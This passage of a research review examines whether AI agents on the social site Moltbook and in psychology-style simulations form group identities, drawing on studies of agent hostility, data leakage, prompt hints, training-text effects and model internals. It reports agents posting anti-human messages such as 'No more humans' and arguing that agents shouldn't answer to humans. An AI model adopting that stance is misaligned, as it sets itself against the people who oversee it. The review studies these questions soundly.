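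The general tone was also mild. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found that posts from about the first week were mostly neutral. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, simulated Reddit discussions with agents and found that the simulations were less toxic than the human originals, and that Moltbook was less toxic still. But a lack of toxicity doesn't rule out favouritism, since the agents in Lee's simulations mostly favoured their own side by being friendlier to it. A polite argument that agents shouldn't have to answer to humans might also not register as toxic.

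*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how conflict, defined as an attack on another agent, spread among 148,000 agents during the site's first month. When a post contained such an attack, so did 13.7% of its comments, compared with 3.6% of the comments on other posts. Later hostile comments were also more common when an early comment was hostile, at 25.9% compared with 11.1%. Agents may have copied the tone of the thread, or a provocative subject may have attracted hostile comments from the start.

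Most hostile comments received no reply, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a tendency to disengage. But agents on Moltbook seldom reply to comments of any kind. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations included a reply to a reply. To show that agents avoid conflict, the researchers would need to find that friendly comments receive replies more often than hostile ones.

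Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analysed posts and comments over more than three months. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but 53% of the replies to negative posts and comments were neutral, and 30% were negative. They conclude that replies tend to neutralize negativity. This fairly describes most replies, but the negative share was well above the 20% found among all comments.

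Neither of these studies separates hostility towards humans from other kinds of negativity. An agent's complaints about spam and about its owner could both count as negative, and Feng and colleagues' measure of conflict covers only attacks on other agents. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents treat humans as an out-group.

### Claims about agents as a group

In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts that present agents as a group with interests of its own. Their data cover 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May 2026. They selected from these the posts about outside events, such as court rulings, security breaches and new AI models, and added 300 ordinary posts for comparison.

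A post counted as a strong identity claim if its author identified with AI agents and the post did at least two of three things: describe agents as sharing a situation, distinguish them from others such as humans or AI companies, or state what agents are owed or threatened by. These criteria are close to what social identity theory would suggest, but a post can meet all of them even if its author has no attachment to the group.

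Cha and Kim's main analysis found 78 strong claims in 1,362 posts. The rate was 3.0% among ordinary posts and 11.9% among posts about law and regulation, which could mean that agents were responding to events that affected them as a group. But only 26 of the 227 authors made a strong claim. Two authors made 44% of all the strong claims, and one author made 46% of those in posts about law and regulation. After Cha and Kim adjusted for differences between authors and posts, the effect of legal events was no longer statistically significant.

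Some of this concentration reflects posting across the whole site, where the most active tenth of authors wrote 78% of all posts. The number of strong claims may also be too high. One language model coded the posts, and a second model that checked 50 of those coded as strong claims gave the same code to only 19. If the second model was right and the same proportion holds throughout, only about 30 of the 78 posts make strong claims.

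Cha and Kim expected claims about new models and benchmark results to concern the status of agents, but 19 of the 21 claims described a threat, while 12 mentioned status (a claim could do both). They suggest that such events invite comparison, which can threaten a group's distinctive position. This fits social identity theory, but the 21 claims came from only eight authors. A language model trained on many worried articles about new AI systems could also write this way, and the model coding the posts might label too many claims as threats for the same reason.

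Cha and Kim compare the most prolific authors to "frame entrepreneurs", the few activists in human movements who turn events into shared grievances. If many human movements begin this way, a group identity could be forming among agents even when the writing is concentrated in a few accounts. But strong claims received no more comments than comparable posts, which suggests that other agents took little interest. Cha and Kim also acknowledge that a few busy accounts with prompts that encourage this kind of writing would produce the same data.

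### Where the posts come from

Posts on Moltbook can't show whether agents have something like a group identity or are imitating one, because both would lead some agents to write against humans. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know each agent's instructions, who started each post and which model wrote it.

OpenClaw agents take their instructions from text files that their owners can write or edit. Wieczorek describes one file that sets out the agent's principles and another that records its name, its tone and whether it identifies as an AI or as something else. The agent fills in the second file during its first conversation with its owner, so it can categorize itself as an AI before it reads any posts on Moltbook. If the owner has also asked for a rebellious character, the agent's complaints about humans are role-play that the owner requested.

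Feng and colleagues' comparison of posts with agents' public descriptions is weak evidence that personas have little influence. Only 5.8% of posts resembled their author's description more closely than 95% of random pairings did, when chance would produce 5%. But an agent's public description isn't the same as its private instructions, and 57% of all posts in the dataset were standard commands for trading a digital token, which would hardly resemble any persona.

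People can also write the posts themselves. In early February, after the "No more humans" messages, Moltbook introduced its first test to keep humans from posting, but Cheong and colleagues report that people can get around it. Reporters and security researchers have found a significant amount of human writing on the site.

Nobody has established how much of the activity on Moltbook humans direct. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity. According to Cheong and colleagues, it estimated that humans may influence a majority of active accounts, and it attributed the site's anti-human hostility to human direction. Feng and colleagues report that it also traced many of the site's viral episodes to humans. This is evidence that the most famous posts were not spontaneous. The method could also easily underestimate owners'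 influence, because an agent that posts on its own schedule may still be following a persona somebody wrote for it.

Even posts that no human directed aren't independent of one another, because OpenClaw agents run on a limited number of models, including Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek. If one model tends to answer questions about its existence by writing "we agents", a thousand accounts running it may do so without having read each other's posts. Agreement among Moltbook accounts may only reflect the defaults of a shared model, so it is weaker evidence of a shared culture than the same agreement among people would be.

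Models are also trained on many stories about machines that turn against people. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", the robots issue a manifesto declaring humanity their enemy and then kill almost everyone. A website where AIs talk among themselves while humans watch could be the opening of such a story, so a model continuing the text plausibly might well produce a speech against humans. "AI Agents United – No more humans" resembles the robots' manifesto, whether a person or a model wrote it.

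Fiction also has loyal robots, and Moltbook has a board where agents share affectionate stories about their humans. If the imitation account is right, an agent's attitude should depend on which kind of story its prompt and the surrounding thread resemble. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same news in two threads, one that begins with grievances and one that begins with gratitude. An agent with a settled attitude towards humans should respond similarly in both. However, people's group identities also depend on the situation, so a change in attitude would be stronger evidence against a fixed hostility to humans than against self-categorization theory.

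### What a forming identity would look like over time

If agents on Moltbook are forming a group identity, their behaviour should change as they interact. Agents that had never referred to agents as "we" should start doing so after encountering others that do, and more often than similar agents without such encounters. The change should spread between agents running different models and affect their actions, such as whose advice they accept. If the agents are only drawing on personas and training text, they could write "we" often from the first day, but the change would not spread in this way.

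The spread of a phrase wouldn't be enough to show that agents identify with a group, because they may repeat wording they have just read. An OpenClaw agent begins each session by reading its logs from that day and the day before, and it also has a long-term memory. To test for repetition, researchers running their own agents on the site could erase the daily logs after a few weeks and stop the agents from seeing further talk about "us". If an agent still wrote and acted as a member of the group, it would be relying on something more lasting than recent text. If its long-term memory now described it as a member, that would be closer to identification.

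Nobody appears to have found this pattern, and few have looked for it. Cha and Kim planned to trace how distinctive phrases from identity claims moved between communities but haven't yet done so, and their data cover only 15 days. Ben chaabane and colleagues found little sign that negative sentiment carried over from one day to the next. They also cite earlier research on Moltbook that found limited evidence of lasting socialization or shared memory. Sentiment is only a rough guide to identity, though, because a group can become more united without becoming more negative.

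Feng and colleagues did find that agents' writing became less like their own descriptions over time. The average similarity between the two fell from 0.509 to 0.476 during agents' first week on the site. For 71% of the agents studied, similarity also fell after their most popular post. This drift would fit self-categorization theory only if the agents were also moving towards a group prototype, which the researchers didn't measure. The drift may instead have come from many agents joining the rush to trade tokens, which produced 356,389 posts on 9 February alone.

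The agents' behaviour in Wang and colleagues' experiment also changed over repeated choices. When both groups consisted of agents, favouritism grew, perhaps because each agent kept notes on its earlier decisions and continued in the same way. When the agents believed that the other group was human, they came to treat the two groups more alike, whereas an emerging loyalty to AIs should have increased the difference.

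## Whether agents recognise the experiment and act out its known result

Wang and colleagues gave their agents a task that psychologists have written about for more than half a century. A large model's training data probably includes the task's result, along with those of Asch's line-judgement experiments and studies of the risky shift. An agent that favours its own group may therefore only be reproducing what human participants did.

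Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, extend this suspicion to nearly every simulation that reproduces a known social pattern. Data leakage means that a model's training data already contained the result being tested for. Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents developing a social convention would look just like agents acting out what they have read about conventions. If so, the two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that watching the agents can't establish which is correct.

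### The naming game

Their example is a study that Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published earlier in 2025. It used the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word. In the simplest version, as Flint and colleagues describe it, a speaker picks a word from its private list. If the hearer's list contains that word, both agents delete all their other words. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word. The whole population ends up using the same word without anyone directing it.

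In the language model version, each agent's prompt described a game of 100 rounds with "Player 2". It listed the available words, the results of past rounds, and the points both players would gain for a match or lose for a mismatch. Populations running on Llama and Claude models settled on a single word.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the program deletes an agent's other words after a match, which makes later matches on the same word more likely whatever the model does. Their more serious objection is that the models may already know the experiment from their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game, in which players gain by choosing alike, and knew that repeating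 a successful word was the best move. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would settle on one word.

The original study had already replaced words with meaningless strings. Barrie and Törnberg think this is not enough, because a model can recognize a game from its structure even without familiar words. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but someone would have to invent one that matters to social science. Otherwise, they think any solution would require strict control over the training data.

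This is a serious problem for minimal group experiments. Replacing "overestimators" with "Kappas" removes a famous detail, but an agent still has to divide points between two strangers from two meaningless groups, which rarely happens outside a psychology laboratory.

### The reply

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the deletion rule works only within a pair. Two agents that agree on one word later meet agents that have agreed on another, and the question is how the whole population comes to agree. They are right, but simple programs with the same rule also reach consensus, so we can learn little about language models from consensus alone.

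Later work relaxed the design. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) lets the model itself decide whether to accept a proposed word, so it can refuse a word it already has or replace its whole list with a new one. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the rewards, and a population of 24 GPT-4o agents still agreed on one of three labels. Agents can therefore join a convention without recognizing a coordination game from its payoffs.

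The reply's best argument against leakage is that the published literature doesn't contain the answer. If two words are interchangeable, knowing that populations converge doesn't tell an agent which word to choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues contrast this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and that result is in the models' training data. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers attributed their choices to existing research, and the researchers concede that leakage may make the game unusable. A minimal group experiment also has a well-known result, so the argument about interchangeable words doesn't apply to it.

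Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked eight models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. They argue that agents with this belief would stick to the first word that worked, so different pairs would use different words and the population would not reach consensus. This argument is less convincing, because an agent can repeat a successful word and still change it after several failures. It also assumes that models' answers indicate how they play, although the researchers warn in the same reply that a model may recognize a game without using that knowledge.

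The experiments that changed the population provide better evidence. Adding a small minority of agents that always used the same word could overturn an established convention. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a convention even without such a minority. Populations also favoured particular words when individual agents had shown no preference, and the favoured words depended on the model. Agents reciting the textbook result, that a population converges on a convention and keeps it, would not produce these findings.

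These results are good evidence against the claim that agents recite a known outcome, but agents may still be using a known strategy. An agent that has learned to match its recent partners would help a convention form, and would also follow a stubborn minority after meeting enough of its members. The convention would be real even though the agent learned the strategy from human writing. Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. Those students are really coordinating too, even if their knowledge helps them do it.

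The reply also cites experiments in which models played the prisoner's dilemma differently from typical people and from fully informed players. This doesn't rule out that the models were acting out a remembered result, because they could have remembered it wrongly. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes an experiment on price bubbles for which o3, GPT-4.1 and two other models correctly identified the original paper's title and authors, but none knew how high the bubble had gone. It had peaked near 1,000, and they generally guessed between 100 and 300. An agent could therefore recognize a study and still act out the wrong result.

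### Changing what the known result would earn

When explanations fit the same behaviour, a test for which they predict different results can distinguish them. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight models by changing the payoffs of familiar games so that the human result was no longer profitable.

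Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game usually earns nothing, but in the altered version it earned 40 points out of 100, so a responder trying to maximise its points should have rejected anything below 40. In the usual game, people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. The only model trained for reasoning was also the only one that rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those from 40 upwards. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which put its threshold near the human one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer.

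Qwen3-32B also defected in 32% of final rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always gave the higher payoff, after cooperating in the first nine rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the usual game, where the other player can no longer retaliate, but not in this one. These two results look like acting out a known experiment. Most of the other models' mistakes match neither the human result nor the new payoffs, so they don't fit that explanation.

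Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers didn't predict any of the behaviours measured. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that recognition drives behaviour. But a study of 12 fairly small models could easily miss a moderate relationship, and larger models may make more use of what they recognise.

In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 agents chose from ten names. With five of the models, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 interactions, so they did not need to negotiate. Bin Tareaf first interpreted this as retrieving a convention rather than forming one. When each agent saw the names in a different order, those five models still reached a convention, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of about 50. Copies of one model apparently preferred the same name, and interaction resolved the remaining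 disagreements.

Neither side of the original dispute had considered that list order might produce instant agreement. Bin Tareaf also reports that rewarding mismatches did not reverse the formation of conventions, and counts this as robustness. That result is worrying as evidence on leakage, because agents responding to the payoffs should have stopped matching.

### Telling the agent which experiment it is in

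Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the effect of recognition by varying how recognisable psychological experiments were to agents. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same task as routine. The task was either the textbook version or a new one with the same structure. In the conformity experiment, for example, agents compared either lines or invented strings of symbols after five scripted peers had answered.

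OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority unless the prompt named the experiment. With the name, it conformed 83.3% of the time when the task used lines and 39.2% when it used symbols. It sometimes stated the correct length before going along with the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name, until Bose also described the agent as warm and keen on group harmony. Given both this persona and the experiment's name, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling a particular study.

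The named prompt contained the phrase "Asch conformity experiment", so it also revealed the behaviour under study. An agent with no knowledge of Asch could have taken "conformity" as an instruction. Bose proposes giving agents the wrong experiment name to test whether they follow the label or recognise the task, but has not yet done so.

Responding to a task labelled as an experiment can't explain all conformity in agents. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted their peers' wrong answers without any mention of an experiment, although the questions were often harder than the line comparisons in Asch's conformity experiments.

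In Bose's minimal group experiment, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. Without a persona, it refused 14.4% of the time when the groups were based on liking Klee or Kandinsky, and 23.8% when the prompt also named the experiment. With invented groups assigned by coin toss, naming the experiment instead lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. When the prompt named the experiment and the model did answer, with no persona or an agreeable one, it gave its own group a lead of 21–25% of the points in the Klee and Kandinsky version and 13–15% in the invented version. Those figures could mislead because refusals removed a different number of answers from each condition, and researchers who discard refusals as faulty output may be discarding the fairest responses.

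### How common recognition and hints are

*The PIMMUR Principles* (version of September 2026) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and keep memories. Prompts should control them as little as possible, agents should be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should check realism against human data. At least 91.1% of the studies failed one or more requirements, and only 14 clearly met all six.

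To test awareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer its purpose and expected outcome. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. A study failed the requirement if at least three models succeeded. The same models also judged whether prompts steered agents towards the expected behaviour, and a study failed if at least three said they did. The table gives results for the kinds of study closest to the theories discussed here. The audit has no separate category for minimal group experiments.

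| Kind of study | Studies | Average recognition rate across models | Studies recognized by at least three models | Studies whose prompts at least three models judged to be steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion dynamics | 57 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 46.9% |
| Conformity | 34 | 83.9% | 84.4% | 40.6% |
| Polarization and echo chambers | 35 | 63.1% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| All studies | 576 | 65.2% | 62.3% | 53.3% |

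The percentages leave out studies with missing information, so the true failure rates may be higher. The figures on steering are also rough, because the models' agreement with human verdicts on 33 simulations ranged from poor to fairly good, and the models tended to treat ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem is getting worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference could also come from the choice of studies.

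### Rebuilding the experiments

The audit's researchers also rebuilt five published simulations. Two of the rebuilds mainly tested the effect of hints in the prompts. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents that people show confirmation bias and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". Removing this instruction lowered the share of agents who ended up believing the news from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster once agents were no longer told to pass them on accurately. The instructions had clearly shaped both results, but even without them the fake news spread beyond the two agents, out of 30, that had started with it.

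The reproduction most often relevant to recognition concerns social balance theory. Fritz Heider proposed that relationships among three people are balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original simulation, which Cisneros-Velarde published in 2024, agents read who was friendly or hostile to whom and then decided how to change their own relationships. The audit's researchers hid these labels, gave the agents personalities and had them work out the relationships from conversation. Across 640 runs of each simulation with Llama 3 70B, balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

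The researchers attribute most of the fall to agents no longer recognizing the theory. The agents' reasoning in the original version supports this, since it often mentioned Heider's theory. But hiding the labels removed information the agents needed as well as a clue to the theory, because an agent can't side with a friend against an enemy without knowing who the enemies are. The missing information doesn't explain the whole fall either, because some agents in the new version noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both. A cleaner test would keep the relationships visible and change only how recognizable the theory is.

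The reproduction of the herd effect has a similar problem. In the original experiment, GPT-4o mini read how many other agents had chosen each answer, while in the new version it had to infer their opinions from a conversation. The odds of it switching answers were about 1.5 times as high in the original. The researchers describe the original herd behaviour as a likely artefact. However, a stated count is clearer evidence of what others think than a conversation, so an agent that used others' answers as evidence should also switch more often when given the count.

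One pattern persisted after researchers changed what the agents could see. In a simulation of network growth, new agents originally saw how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest. The researchers then hid these numbers and let each newcomer talk to the existing members before choosing up to three friends. The distribution of friendships kept much the same shape in networks of 300 agents. The cause may still have changed, because newcomers could no longer simply pick the agents with the most friends. They may have preferred those who seemed friendly.

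### What recognition does and does not establish

A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not recall it when it is only asked to divide ten points. The reproductions can't show whether agents recall the experiment while taking part in it, because the researchers tested recognition on models from 2026 but ran the simulations on older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. To connect recognition with behaviour, they would need to measure both in the same model.

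Human participants also guess what experimenters want. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. That dependence is a good reason to reject a result. But Hornsey reports that people in minimal group experiments behave much the same whether or not they know the hypothesis, so knowing it isn't enough to dismiss their favouritism. Results from agents should be judged the same way, by whether behaviour changes with what the agents know about the hypothesis or believe the experimenter wants.

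Several of the six requirements, including varied profiles and comparison with human data, matter for predicting what people will do but not much for this question. A group of identical agents can show real favouritism or polarization even if no human group resembles it. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that are only about how a collection of machines behaves.

Requiring interaction can even make it harder to find causes. The audit fails a simulation if no agent's response affects another agent, which would exclude studies with scripted peers. But Asch scripted the majority in his experiments with people, and the histories that Chen wrote for agents gave better evidence about causes than free interaction had. A study needs interaction to show that a group of agents produces polarization by itself, but not to find out what makes one agent change its opinion.

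Few studies check whether a model already knows an experiment from its training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. New scenarios reduce the risk of leakage, but Barrie and Törnberg are right that a model may still recognise the experiment's structure.

### Redesigning the experiments

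Researchers can't ensure that a capable model was never trained on text about Tajfel's experiments, but they can design experiments in which repeating his result would not match what social identity theory predicts. The theory predicts less favouritism when the groups have nothing worth comparing. A researcher could keep the groups and points the same and change only whether the groups differ on something they both value. An agent repeating Tajfel's result would favour its own group in both conditions.

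For group polarization, researchers could test groups in which most of the arguments not yet shared oppose the group's initial lean. The persuasive-arguments account predicts a reversal in this case, whereas agents acting out the known result would become more extreme, as long as they could see which way the group leaned at the start.

Varying what the prompt reveals about the experiment would show whether agents are recalling its known result or following hints in the prompt. One version could name only the original researchers, which would reveal the expected result only to an agent that knows their work. Another could describe the expected behaviour without naming a study, which should influence any agent that follows hints. A third could give a false name or a false expectation.

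| Change to the experiment | Recall of a known result | Obedience to a hint | The theory's own cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only the original researchers | The known result becomes stronger, if the agent hadn't already recognized the study | Little change | Little change |
| Describe the opposite result as the expected one | Little change, if the agent still recognizes the task | Behaviour reverses | Little change |
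| Minimal group: remove what the groups could compare | Favouritism remains | Favouritism remains if the prompt still draws attention to the groups | Social identity theory: favouritism falls |
| Polarization: make most unshared arguments oppose the group's lean | The group becomes more extreme | Depends on the instructions | Persuasive arguments: the group moves back or changes sides |

Researchers should also ask copies of the same model, in separate calls, which experiment they think they are in and what participants in it usually do. *Machine Spirits* shows why the second question is necessary. If agents are mistaken about the result and their choices match that mistaken idea, they are probably acting it out. Recall is a poor explanation if their choices follow the changed conditions instead.

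Researchers could reduce hints in the minimal group experiment by including several irrelevant facts about each recipient in the prompt, so that group membership isn't the only difference between recipients. In polarization studies, they should not instruct agents to agree, defend their side or resist opposing evidence, unless they are testing the effect of that instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests finding such hints by asking whether the simulation would still run without a sentence but would probably lose its result. Researchers can test this by deleting the sentence and running the experiment again.

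## What training text and model internals can show

A language model could have learned from ordinary writing that people speak well of "us" and badly of "them", even if it had never encountered Tajfel's experiments. Researchers have found this pattern in the sentences that models write, and have strengthened or weakened it by changing the training text, which shows that it comes from that text. To understand the pattern, we also need to know whether it extends beyond such sentences and what produces it inside the model.

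### "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", at least 1,000 of each per model. A separate program classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Hu and colleagues call it in-group solidarity when "We are" sentences are positive more often than "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility when "They are" sentences are negative more often than "We are" sentences. Many of the models, such as GPT-2, are now only of historical interest, but this is one of the few studies that changed the training text to see what happens.

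Of the 56 models tested on the bare phrases, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Across these models, the odds ratio was 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. If 30 of every 100 "They are" sentences are positive, the odds of a positive sentence are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 0.83, so about 45 of every 100 "We are" sentences are positive. In this example, a "We are" sentence is about 50% more likely to be positive, although the paper describes the ratio as "93% more likely".

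Human writing has a similar slant. In four collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, the ratios were 1.68 and 1.70.

But neither phrase assigns the model to a group. Companies and clubs often introduce themselves with "We are", and one GPT-2 sentence describes "a group of talented young people". People advertise themselves more often than they advertise others, so the kinds of text each phrase appears in may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues found similar results with other openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe", but companies write "We believe" too.

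### Changing the training text

To test the influence of training text, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) 12 models from three families on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the odds ratio for hostility rose from 1.83 to 6.50.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the posts. One version was complete, and the others kept half or none of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Keeping half lowered the biases only slightly, and removing all of one kind lowered them further. Removing all of both kinds returned the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and solidarity almost disappeared.

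This is good evidence that training text causes the pattern. Some of the drop could come from less training on partisan posts, because none of the seven versions removed the same number of random sentences as a control. But less training would only leave the model closer to the original GPT-2, and solidarity fell below the original level.

The dose effect doesn't show that the model merely copied the frequency of each kind of sentence. If it had, keeping half of the positive "we" sentences would have halved the odds of writing one, and with them the odds ratio for solidarity. Removing them all would have made the model more positive about "them" than about "us". Neither seems to have happened. The model probably kept some of what it had learned in pretraining, and the filter may have missed many relevant sentences.

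In Devitt's press release *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, a co-author said that removing in-group solidarity from the training text also reduced hostility to the out-group. If so, the same process might produce both. But Hu and colleagues measure hostility as a ratio that compares "They are" sentences with "We are" sentences, so it can fall without any change in how the model writes about "them".

The odds ratio for hostility can fall even when "they" sentences stay just as negative. Suppose 20 of 100 "we" sentences are negative and 50 are positive, while 40 of 100 "they" sentences are negative. The odds ratio is 2.67. Deleting the 50 positive "we" sentences leaves 20 negative ones out of 50, or 40%, the same share as for "they" sentences, so the ratio drops to 1. In a 2023 preprint of their paper, Hu and colleagues report that the model's "We are" sentences became more neutral after this removal,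 and they mention no change in its "They are" sentences. The share of negative "They are" sentences, on its own, would show whether hostility really fell.

### Newer models and later stages of training

Hu and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further. Instruction tuning reduced hostility but not solidarity. Models trained on people's preferences between replies showed less of both, but they received a different prompt, which put a random sentence from the web before the request. For some of the few models that could answer both kinds of prompt, switching the prompt alone changed the result considerably. The comparison therefore can't show how much of that reduction came from training.

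The pattern also appears in Chinese, though often weakly. Geng Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 297,600 responses from ten models for *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups*. Nearly all the odds ratios were above 1, but many were between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30 of every 100 "They" sentences were positive, a ratio of 1.2 would mean that only about 34 of every 100 "We" sentences were. Base models leaned more towards hostility than solidarity, and instruction-tuned models were generally more balanced. Differences in toxicity were more persistent but also small, roughly 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

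The results also depended on which group the sentence was about. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the ratios were typically above 1.4 for categories such as gender and nationality, but close to or below 1 for ethnicity and education. For sexual orientation, sentences that began with "we" were more toxic on average across the models. A general tendency to favour one's own side would not by itself produce these differences. They suggest that models have learned different things about different groups, or that developers have trained them to be more careful about some groups than others.

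Later training could also explain an exception in experiments on agents, where models may not discount the answers of a human majority. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers have trained models to defer to people. They also offer a simpler explanation, that models already assume unlabelled participants are human, so labelling them as human changes little. Comparing base and trained versions of the same model would help to decide between these explanations.

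*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sentence test on five newer models and added political personas. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences for solidarity or hostility from 0 to 100, and its scores differed from human ones by 12.6 points on average. Without a persona, GPT-4.1's own "They are" sentences scored 45 for hostility. The score rose to 69 when the model played a liberal and 87 when it played a conservative. Llama 3.1's score rose from 64 without a persona to 91 as a liberal and 95 as a conservative.

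We would expect such large changes if the models were playing characters. But self-categorization theory also predicts that people will write differently when a political identity is prominent, so we can't use the personas to decide between these accounts.

Prama and colleagues found much lower scores in OLMoE, an open model whose training text they describe as free of social media. Without a persona, it scored 20 for solidarity and 13 for hostility, while the other five models averaged about 68 and 59. They attribute the difference to the training text, which is possible, and the related model OLMo showed the weakest favouritism in Lee's simulations. But OLMoE is also small and has a different design, and its training text includes a large general collection of web pages, which probably contains some political argument. Comparing finished models therefore can't isolate the effect of one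 kind of text.

### Why the origin doesn't settle the question

*Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on Hu and colleagues' study, attributes the bias to human behaviour that models likely absorb from their training data. That is almost certainly right, but models could have learned a working process for telling friends from rivals in the same way.

Both the imitation account and the analogue account therefore allow favouritism to depend on training text. Hu and colleagues' removals are evidence only against the view that models favour "us" whatever their training text contains. Hardly anyone holds that view, since an untrained model produces only noise.

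Testing how far the effect of the text extends would separate the two accounts. Suppose researchers fine-tuned a model on partisan posts and then had it divide points between Blue and Gold agents. If it had learned only which words tend to follow "They are", its divisions should stay the same. If the posts had strengthened a more general process, it should favour Blue more, even though the posts never mention Blue. Hu and colleagues measured only sentences, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

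An agent can also develop a bias that has no example in its training text, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. In an invented example, an agent hires one Gold worker, gets a poor result by chance and hires only Blue workers from then on, so it never finds out that Gold workers are just as good. The agent would be biased against a group, but it wouldn't need to belong to either group to acquire that bias, so the bias wouldn't support social identity theory.

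### Looking inside the models

Nobody appears to have found where an agent internally represents belonging to an arbitrary group, then changed that representation to see whether the agent's choices change. The closest work is on sentence completion.

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched four base models for the parts that make "we" sentences more positive than "they" sentences. A language model processes text in layers, and the components of each layer pass their results to later ones through connections that Prama and colleagues call edges. They prompted the models with "we" or "they" combined with one of 165 identities, and measured how much more probability the models gave to happy next words than to unhappy ones.

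For each edge, they estimated how much this score would change if the edge carried the signal from a corrupted prompt, which in the main version had a meaningless string such as "abc" in place of the identity. They then replaced the signals on the 1% of edges with the highest estimates and compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random edges. The last column of the table shows how many edges were among the 300 most important for both positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences.

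| Model | Fall in bias score, selected edges | Fall in bias score, random edges | Edges shared by "we" and "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 76% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 33% |

The selected edges clearly mattered more than random ones. But replacing their signals also made the models much worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. A model that is worse at predicting words in general may also give less probability to happy words. Prama and colleagues accept this, and don't claim to have removed the bias selectively. A better comparison would use edges that had low estimated effects on the bias, but whose replacement does the same general damage.

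They also conclude that the bias is concentrated in a small number of edges, but their figures only partly support this. In the main version of the test, when they kept only the 30 most important edges and disabled the rest, the score differed from the full model's by 61–86%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the rest of the network.

The important edges also changed with further training. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on Shakespeare, only 2% of its top 300 edges for "we" were the same as before. Training designed to reduce the bias left 98% of the top 300 in place in GPT-2 Small and none in Llama 3. The models may have no stable mechanism for the bias. Alternatively, many edges may be almost equally important, so small changes could alter which 300 rank highest out of more than half a million.

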